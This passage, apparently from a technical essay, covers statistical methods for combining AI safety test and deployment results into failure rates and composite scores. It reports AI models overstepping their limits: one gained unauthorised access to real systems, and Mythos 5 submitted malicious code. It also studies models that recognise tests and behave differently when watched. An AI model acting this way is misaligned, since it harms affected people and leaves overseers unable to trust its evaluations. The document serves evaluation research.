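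Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example of how the choice of records affects the apparent rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts with a two-stage filter, using Claude to review 9.2 million of them in the second stage. It found no further cases as severe.

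Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 2,600 times the rate of four in 481 million. Many of these transcripts came from tests and training, so neither figure is a deployment failure rate, but reviewers of deployment logs face the same choice of denominator. A clustering model fitted to the two counts would correctly find that the rates differ, but its output would not show that the difference comes from which transcripts people searched.

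### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so its failure rate can be higher or lower than in deployment. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two cases. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, in which case the test overstates the deployment rate. A model may also behave unusually well because it suspects a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), and the test then understates the rate.

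*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project in the July incident, but caused no real-world harm. To find out whether the behaviour was a one-off, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

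The newer Anthropic models had low rates, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall reflects better alignment and how much reflects better recognition of tests. This makes pooling test and deployment results difficult, because the models with the best test results may be the ones whose tests predict deployment worst.

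GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem. Its rate of 32% might be lower against targets it believed were real, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. In the original incident, Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated, although they were real people.

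Excluding runs in which the model's reasoning mentions suspicion of a test would miss many runs in which the model recognised one. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, but the model probably recognised some tests without saying so in its reasoning.

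In a replication of the incident, six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. A benchmark that only asks questions about harmful actions could therefore give a low failure rate for a model that takes those actions during a long task.

The model's ability to recognise tests could, by itself, produce the counts in the worked case. Suppose a model fails in 1% of deployment sessions and recognises 95% of tests. If it never fails in the tests it recognises and fails in 1% of the others, its overall failure rate in tests is 0.05%, and 2,000 tests have a 37% chance of containing no failures.

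### Reweighting tests by expected use

The simplest correction for an unrepresentative mix of tasks is to estimate a failure rate for each category of test and weight the categories by how common they are in deployment:

$$\theta_{\text{deploy}} = \sum_c w_c\,\theta_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the expected share of category $c$ in real use.

Suppose the 2,000 clean tests consist of 1,900 short questions and 100 long agent tasks, but half of all deployment sessions are long agent tasks. With a flat prior on each failure rate, the estimates are 0.05% for short questions and 0.98% for agent tasks. Weighting them equally gives 0.52%, about ten times the estimate from treating all 2,000 tests as alike. The estimate is higher, even before anyone has seen a failure in deployment, because so few of the tests were agent tasks.

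*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach* builds these weights into a larger model. The model divides use into domains, such as coding and law, and subdomains, such as coding in Python and in C++. It shares information between subdomains of the same domain but treats the domains as independent. It uses weights from the operational profile to combine the subdomain results into a result for each domain, and the domain results into one for the whole system. A vendor, a programmer and a Python developer can each get the figure that suits their use.

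The model assumes that tasks are independent and that each starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier tasks. The paper says that long agent workflows violate this assumption and need a different model, so this one does not cover some of the deployments that worry safety evaluators most.

Reweighting corrects only for differences in the mix of categories. It assumes that failures on coding tasks, for example, are as common in deployment as in tests, so it does not correct for missing safeguards, models recognizing that they are being tested, or failures that reviewers overlook. If a category has no tests, as with evading human oversight in the analysis Caban cites, its estimate comes entirely from the prior or from related categories.

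### A bias term for tests

If the same task can fail at different rates in tests and in deployment, an evaluator can model the difference as a shift in the log-odds, as between two versions of a model:

$$\text{logit}(\theta_{\text{deploy}}) = \text{logit}(\theta_{\text{test}}) + b, \qquad b \sim N(m, s^2).$$

Here $m$ is the expected bias and $s$ is the uncertainty about it. If both are zero, the two rates are equal and the results pool completely.

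In the worked case, with a flat prior on the test rate and $m = 0$, the estimated deployment rate is about 0.25% at $s = 1$ and 0.56% at $s = 2$. Setting $m = 0$ means the evaluator thinks tests are as likely to be too harsh as too lenient. An evaluator who expects failures to be about three times as common in deployment as in tests would set $m = \log 3$, which raises the estimate at $s = 1$ to 0.47%.

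For comparison, the standard deviation in log-odds was about 2.5 across the nine benchmarks in the study by Hardy and colleagues, and about 0.8 across the scaffolds. If deployment differed from tests as much as those benchmarks differed from each other, setting $s = 1$ would be overconfident. But these figures describe success on tasks, so they are only a rough guide.

An evaluator can't estimate the bias $b$ from one pair of test and deployment results, because a large $b$ can't be told apart from a high deployment rate. Estimating it requires earlier cases with both kinds of data, such as previous models that took the same tests and then had enough deployment sessions reviewed. Even those cases may be out of date if newer models recognise tests more often.

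Unlike a Dirichlet process mixture, the bias model gives zero probability to the two rates being exactly equal. This seems more realistic here, since it is hard to see why tests and deployment would have exactly the same failure rate.

### A limit on how much tests may count

When nobody can estimate the bias, it is simpler to cap how much the deployment estimate borrows from tests. Zhou and colleagues used such a cap in basket trials. If an evaluator applied it here and let tests count for no more than the deployment sessions, the 2,000 clean tests would count as 100. Even if the evaluator then pooled everything, the estimated deployment rate would be 0.99%.

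If the cap lets tests count for at most $c$ times as much as the deployment sessions, clean tests can't push the estimate below about $1/(1+c)$ of the estimate from deployment data alone. At $c = 1$, they can at most halve it, however many there are. The drawback is that an evaluator whose tests do represent deployment throws away 95% of them in this example.

The methods give very different answers from the same four numbers:

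| Treatment of the 2,000 clean tests | Estimated deployment failure rate |
|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 0.10% |
| Bias term, $m = 0$, $s = 1$ | 0.25% |
| Dirichlet process mixture, α = 1 | 0.43% |
| Bias term, $m = 0$, $s = 2$ | 0.56% |
| Cap at 100 trials, then complete pooling | 0.99% |
| Tests ignored | 1.96% |

The highest estimate is about twenty times the lowest. The counts provide little evidence about which is right, so the evaluator has to choose based on what they know about the tests. An evaluator can justify a small $s$ or a high cap if they have checked that the tasks, scaffold and safeguards match those in deployment, and have some evidence that the model doesn't treat tests differently. Without such evidence, it is safer to act on the estimate from the deployment sessions alone.

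### What 100 sessions cannot show

Suppose the reviewers had found no failures in their 100 sessions. The Bayes factor for merging would have been 96, and the estimated deployment rate about 0.06%. But even if the true deployment rate were 1%, the reviewers would have a 37% chance of finding no failures. The evaluator would then have counts of 0 in 2,000 and 0 in 100, the same counts that a model safe in both settings would usually produce.

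Every method that uses only counts receives the same input in these two situations, so it has to give the same output. A different α, a looser definition of a cluster or a different prior on partitions would change what the evaluator assumes about the deployment rate without adding evidence about it. More tests would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in tests, and more benchmarks would do the same for other tests, but neither would make the 100 sessions more informative.

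Only more deployment data can do that. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, reviewers need to read about $3/\theta$ sessions. That is 300 sessions for a rate of 1%, 3,000 for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%. And one failure is often not enough, as the worked case shows. If the observed deployment rate stayed at 1% while the reviewers read more, the evidence against a shared rate would build up slowly at first:

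| Deployment result | Evidence, compared with 0 failures in 2,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 to 1 for a shared rate |
| 3 in 300 | 1.7 to 1 against |
| 10 in 1,000 | 91 to 1 against |

Reviewers may not be able to read 1,000 sessions, but they can read the one that failed and learn more from it than from the failure count alone. If the model failed while using a tool that none of the tests included, the 2,000 clean tests provide almost no evidence about how often it will fail that way again, and the evaluator can build new tests around that tool. If it failed on a request very similar to hundreds that it handled safely in tests, the evaluator has reason to check whether the model had recognised that those were tests.

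## What else must hold before results are combined into one safety score?

When a mixture merges A and B, it uses both sets of trials to estimate one failure rate. A leaderboard that averages A, B and C combines rates that may all differ, and somebody has to choose how much each one counts. Clustering can support pooling the trials, but it can't supply the weights for the average.

The mixture's estimates for A, B and C were 5.9%, 6.2% and 30.7%. They lead to very different composite scores:

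| How the evaluator combines the three rates | Composite |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 14.2% |
| Weights from expected use (45%, 45%, 10%) | 8.5% |
| Equal weight for each cluster, {A, B} and {C} | 18.3% |
| Highest rate only | 30.7% |

The 14.2% is the chance of a failure in one trial of a test picked at random from the three. The 8.5% is the chance that a user's request leads to a failure if 45% of requests resemble A, 45% resemble B and 10% resemble C, and if the tests predict deployment. The 18.3% has no obvious interpretation. Its weights also depend on the results, since C's weight would drop from a half to a third if C improved enough to be grouped with A and B.

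The choice of weights can change which model looks safer. Suppose a rival model fails 11% of the time on all three tests. It looks safer than the first model under equal weights (11% against 14.2%) but less safe under the use-based ones (11% against 8.5%). The first model is the better choice only if C-like requests make up less than about 20% of use, and clustering cannot determine that share.

By comparison, pooling hardly affects the average. Without any pooling, the composites would be 14.7% and 9.1% instead of 14.2% and 8.5%. Pooling moves the estimates for A and B toward each other, so their sum barely changes. It doesn't improve precision much either. The use-based composite has a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points if A and B are separate and 2.2 if they share a rate. Combining the mixture's narrower intervals for A and B as if they were independent would give 1.6 points,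 which is too small because results that share a rate also share the error in estimating it. Computing the composite separately for every draw from the sampler avoids this mistake. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) notes more generally that the effect of ignoring such dependence varies with the aggregation rule, the weights and the correlations.

Similar rates don't make an average more meaningful. Gray Swan reports that jailbreak attempts break Gemini 4 Neon's chemical-weapons safeguards 5.7% of the time and its biological-weapons safeguards 6.2%, and that the model cheats in 8.0% of ordinary agent tasks. These rates average 6.6%, but it is hard to think of a decision that depends on that figure.

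### When one failure is far graver than another

Weights can reflect severity as well as frequency. Suppose A tests requests for help with weapons, and one failure there does as much harm as 100 failures on B or C. With the use-based weights, A then accounts for about 98% of the expected harm. C has the highest failure rate of the three, but halving it would reduce the total by only about half a percent. The composite is almost entirely A's failure rate, estimated from 50 trials, multiplied by a guessed severity figure.

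*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average has a related problem. Suppose three equally weighted scores run from 0 to 1, and the third is critical. A system that scores 1, 1 and 0 fails completely on the critical score, but its average of 0.67 is higher than that of a system that scores 0.5 on everything. Changing the weights doesn't remove the problem, because a similar pair of systems exists for any set of positive weights. The paper concludes that a composite score may be used to rank systems that have already met the critical requirements, but not to decide whether they meet them.

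One alternative is to judge a model by its worst result, so that good results can't hide a bad one. But the highest failure rate may not be the most serious (here it is C's, not A's), and improvements on the other tests don't change the score. Chance also affects a maximum more than an average. If twelve benchmarks all have a true failure rate of 6% and 50 trials each, the highest observed rate will be about 12% on average. A mixture helps because pooling the twelve results pulls the highest estimate back toward 6%, but it could also pull down the estimate for a benchmark that really is worse.

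A separate limit for each kind of failure usually works better than a single worst-case rule, because the evaluator can set a strict limit for weapons and a looser one for minor failures. Clustering affects limits much more than averages. Suppose A and B each have a limit of 10%. The probability that at least one exceeds it is about 5% if they share a rate and 32% if their rates are separate. Averaging over the partitions gives about 9%. If the evaluator has good reason to think A and B measure different things and should never be merged, the correct probability rises from 9% to 32%, while the equal-weight composite rises by only half a percentage point.

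### How HELM Safety and AILuminate work

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) computes a composite score as the plain mean of five benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and first applied it to 24 language models. The benchmarks are BBQ (social bias), SimpleSafetyTests (100 plainly harmful requests), HarmBench, AnthropicRedTeam (attacks written to make a model misbehave) and XSTest. A model's BBQ score is its accuracy. For the other four, two language models rate how harmless each response is.

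The composite is the mean of five benchmarks, so BBQ has a fifth of the weight even though it mostly tracks reasoning. The three easy sets of harmful requests keep the mean high but barely separate the models, so most of the useful information about refusals comes from HarmBench. But a model that lost 20 points on HarmBench would lose only four on the composite.

The choice of HarmBench version matters too. Kaiyom and colleagues also ran nine models on a version with automatically generated attacks, and scores fell by 26% on average. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 0.913 to 0.625, which would have lowered its composite by almost six points had the harder version replaced the standard one. GPT-4o mini rose from fourth place to second. Kaiyom and colleagues acknowledge that HELM Safety can't establish that a model is safe, because it doesn't cover all risks. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind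 it, put the underlying HELM software into maintenance mode in June 2026.

AILuminate, from the non-profit association MLCommons, gives grades instead. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe how it tests chatbots on 12 categories of hazard and counts the share of responses that violate its rules. The top grade has an absolute threshold, and the others depend on a reference system:

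| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

The overall grade uses all the responses together, so each category counts in proportion to its number of prompts. The official test has 12,000 private prompts per language, according to MLCommons. If they were evenly divided among the categories, a chatbot that failed on 12% of the prompts about indiscriminate weapons and on none of the others would have an overall rate of 1%. Against a reference rate of 2%, it would earn a Very Good. A chatbot that failed on 1% of the prompts in every category would get the same grade. The separate grades for each hazard would show the difference, which is a good reason to publish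 both kinds.

The reference rate is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. As small models improve, a chatbot's grade can fall even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Comparing grades from different years therefore doesn't measure improvement the way comparing failure rates does.

The software that judges the responses is the largest known source of error. Its designers tried to avoid missing unsafe responses, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the effect on grades is substantially limited because the same bias affects the reference system. But the bias doesn't cancel out. Suppose 0.5% of a chatbot's responses and 1% of the reference's are unsafe, and the software wrongly flags 1% of safe responses. The recorded rates are then about 1.5% and 2%, so the ratio rises from 0.5 to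 0.75 and the grade drops from Very Good to Good. No system could earn Excellent at that error rate. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a result's margin of error can span several grades.

### The dashboard for the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks by risk and tested 18 models on them. They presented each item in its original form, in four variations meant to preserve the harm, and in a simulated agent task. The original form doesn't count toward the score because models may have seen it in training.

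Users can choose between an average, which combines a model's scores on the variations and the agent tasks, and a "worst-case" score, which averages each item's lowest score. Switching to the worst-case score lowers every model's result by 14 to 37 points out of 100. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same average (72.35 and 72.42), but their worst-case scores are 50.3 and 35.8.

This difference matters for misuse because an attacker can try several wordings. Suppose one model fails on every version of 10% of the items, and another fails on each of an item's five versions independently with probability 10%. Both average 90. If each item is scored by its worst version, the first model still scores 90, but the second scores 59. The worst-case score is closer to what a persistent attacker would face. It is also more sensitive to faulty rewrites, because taking the minimum gives extra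 influence to any rewrite that made an item harder. A human rater judged that only 83% of a sample of the rewritten items preserved the original harm.

Even the near-tie between the two averages depends on how the versions are weighted. Each average gives half the weight to the agent task and half to the four variations together. If all five versions counted equally, Gemma would lead by about 76 to 72.5.

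Even in the worst-case setting, the dashboard averages the minima over items and then, judging by the published figures, takes a plain mean of the four categories, so the result doesn't single out the worst kind of risk. In the overview by company, xAI scores 59.6 and Z.ai 59.3, but their lowest category scores, both for harmful manipulation, are 41.4 and 48.1 respectively. Ranking companies by their weakest category would instead put Z.ai ahead of xAI and Alibaba ahead of Google.

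Another control adjusts for capability, on the reasoning that the same behaviour is more dangerous in a more capable model. If $s$ is the safety score and $c$ is a capability score, both out of 100, the dashboard computes

$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}(100-c)^{w},$$

and the user picks $w$. Take one model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60, and a second with 60 and 20. The first leads by 80 to 60 at $w = 0$, but the second leads by 69 to 57 at $w = 0.5$. Neither value of $w$ is more correct than the other. The dashboard at least lets readers see how much the ranking depends on it.

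### Combining two opposite errors

Any composite score that covers both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones must weight the two. Suppose model P complies with 10% of harmful requests and refuses 2% of harmless ones, while model Q complies with 2% and refuses 10%. If half the requests are harmful, both have an error rate of 6%. If only a fifth are harmful, P's error rate is 3.6% and Q's is 8.4%, and if four-fifths are harmful, the figures swap. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that every aggregate score assumes a share of unsafe items and a weight for a missed refusal relative to an unnecessary one.

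The newest composite is an index of five evaluations, introduced on December 1 in *Toward a safer future* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The index is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The company restricted the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, which makes a heavy weight on refusals easier to defend than it would be for medical questions, for example.

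One of the five evaluations is a version of FORTRESS. Scale Labs reports this benchmark differently on its own leaderboard, where it ranks models by risk score and shows the over-refusal score separately. Readers who care equally about both have the numbers they need but must weigh them themselves.

### The case for one score anyway

The best argument for a standard composite is that it limits selective reporting. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models as of March 2024. Developers also tended to report narrow and idiosyncratic selections. Buyers can't compare models when each developer picks its own tests, but a fixed set of tests with fixed weights lets them do so, even if the weights are debatable.

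Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's overall grade for readers without technical training who must decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. Anyone making that decision has to trade one risk against another, even without a written formula. Publishing a formula lets others challenge the trade-off, and a threshold announced in advance is harder to adjust for a favoured supplier than a general impression of twelve separate results.

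These arguments support using a composite score to compare models or as one step in a decision, but not treating a good score as enough on its own. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* warns against relying solely on the benchmark to assess safety.

### Objections from a review of 210 benchmarks

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and compared them with practice in safety engineering. Engineers usually treat risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much harm it does. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

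They also object to reading an observed failure rate as the probability of harm. A benchmark might show how often a model fails when someone makes a dangerous request, but the risk also depends on how often people make such requests. In one worked example, they estimate the yearly cost of copyright claims for a medium-sized platform that uses GPT-4 Turbo:

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Failure rate on HarmBench's copyright items | 0.6% |
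| Share of queries that are relevant attacks | 1% |
| Share of failures that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% |
| Queries per year | 3.6 million |
| Average damages | $31,591 |

Multiplying these gives about 0.4 lawsuits and $14,000 a year. Most of the inputs are rough guesses, and Yu and colleagues present the total only as an order of magnitude. But the calculation shows that a failure rate leaves out four of the five factors, which come from outside the benchmark.

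Another example concerns teenagers who ask chatbots for help with mental health. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each responded inadequately in 12.5% of test scenarios about suicide attempts. Yu and colleagues still estimate that the potential harm is about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. This estimate reflects exposure rather than observed harm. A mixture could reasonably pool the two failure rates, but someone deciding where to intervene first would treat the two products differently.

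Other objections concern coverage. By their count, 81% of the benchmarks test only known, predefined risks, and 68% use single-turn interactions. No choice of weights can fix that, since a risk that nobody tested has no rate to weight. The objections about severity and prevalence, by contrast, are reasons not to weight composites equally by default, and they show what information an evaluator would need to choose better weights.

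### How a developer could influence the clusters

A developer can improve a plain average by adding easy benchmarks. If a model fails on 16% of a hard benchmark and 4% of an easy one, its average failure rate is 10%. With twenty such easy benchmarks instead of one, the average is 4.6%.

Splitting easy prompts into more benchmarks also works on a Dirichlet process mixture, because clusters with more results attract new results more strongly. In an invented example, result D has 8 failures in 50 trials, and the developer also has 1,000 easy prompts with 40 failures. The table shows what happens to D when the developer reports the easy prompts as different numbers of benchmarks. It assumes α = 1, a flat base distribution, and that all the easy results belong to one cluster.

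| How the developer reports the 1,000 easy prompts | Probability that D joins them | D's estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 benchmark of 1,000 | 5% | 16.7% |
| 20 benchmarks of 50 | 51% | 10.9% |
| 100 benchmarks of 10 | 84% | 6.7% |

D's estimate falls by more than half across the three rows, even though the evidence is identical and only the number of labels changes. The developer could strengthen the effect by running fewer trials on the hard benchmark, which would leave less evidence about whether it belongs with the easy ones.

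This can also happen without bad intent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that safety benchmarks duplicate one another, so an evaluator who collects every available benchmark may end up with many near-copies of the same easy test.

Pre-registration would prevent part of the problem. If the evaluator publishes the benchmarks, number of trials, scorers, α and weights before anyone runs the tests, a developer can't respond to a bad result on D by adding twenty easy benchmarks, splitting an old one or switching to a smaller α. But a developer who has already tested the model privately knows which benchmarks are easy and can register a padded list. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the list, or at least be able to remove duplicates.

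The evaluator can also make padding less effective. Emmerson and colleagues remove items whose wording overlaps heavily and cap the number of items from each benchmark. For a mixture, it matters more to define in advance what counts as one result, such as all prompts of one type with one scorer in one setting. The 1,000 easy prompts would then count once. Uncertain pooling often uses a prior that makes all partitions equally likely, which also removes the advantage of a large cluster. Under that prior, with the easy results in one cluster, D's probability of joining them would be 5% in every row.

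To help prevent a different kind of manipulation, MLCommons keeps its official prompts private and doesn't disclose which models judge the responses. A developer who knew the judge models could use them to filter its system's responses and get a perfect score without the system being perfectly safe.

### A procedure for evaluators

The following steps keep the estimation of rates separate from the choice of weights:

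1. **Define the quantity.** Write down what the number should mean and which decision it will inform, such as the chance that a customer's request to a particular product leads to a serious failure. If the decision depends on several limits, a composite may be unnecessary.

2. **Align direction and scoring.** Make sure that a higher number is worse on every test, and that the tests don't reward opposite behaviours, which can make a composite partly cancel itself out. Score all the responses with the same scorer where possible. Count near-identical prompts and repeated attempts as the partly redundant evidence they are.

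3. **Decide which results may ever merge.** Base this on what the tests contain, how they score responses and how many other models perform on them, not on the failure rates at hand. Then give every forbidden partition a prior probability of zero. In practice this means running a separate mixture within each permitted group.

4. **Fix the priors, weights and limits.** Choose α, the base distribution and the weights before seeing the results, and publish them with the reasons. Weights should come from evidence about use and severity. Where there is none, equal weights are a convention and the evaluator should label them as one.

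5. **Fit the model.** Compute the composite, and the probability of breaking each limit, within every draw from the sampler, so that both include the uncertainty about the grouping.

6. **Check the predictions.** Run some new trials or hold some back. If A and B really share a rate, another 50 trials of B should produce 8 or more failures only about 3% of the time. A count that high would be a reason to separate them.

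7. **Vary the settings.** Refit with smaller and larger values of α, another base distribution and each benchmark left out in turn. For the weights, *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for robots and similar systems, recommends ranking the systems under at least three sets of weights and flagging any reversals. The rival model with a failure rate of 11% would get such a flag.

8. **Report the parts beside the composite.** For each result, give the count, the estimate from its own trials, the estimate from the mixture and the co-clustering probabilities. State the weights next to the composite and list any limit that the model may have broken. Also write out what the score leaves out. When Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 users of their dashboard, 20 reported that they understood what the score represented, but only 10 that they understood what it did not.
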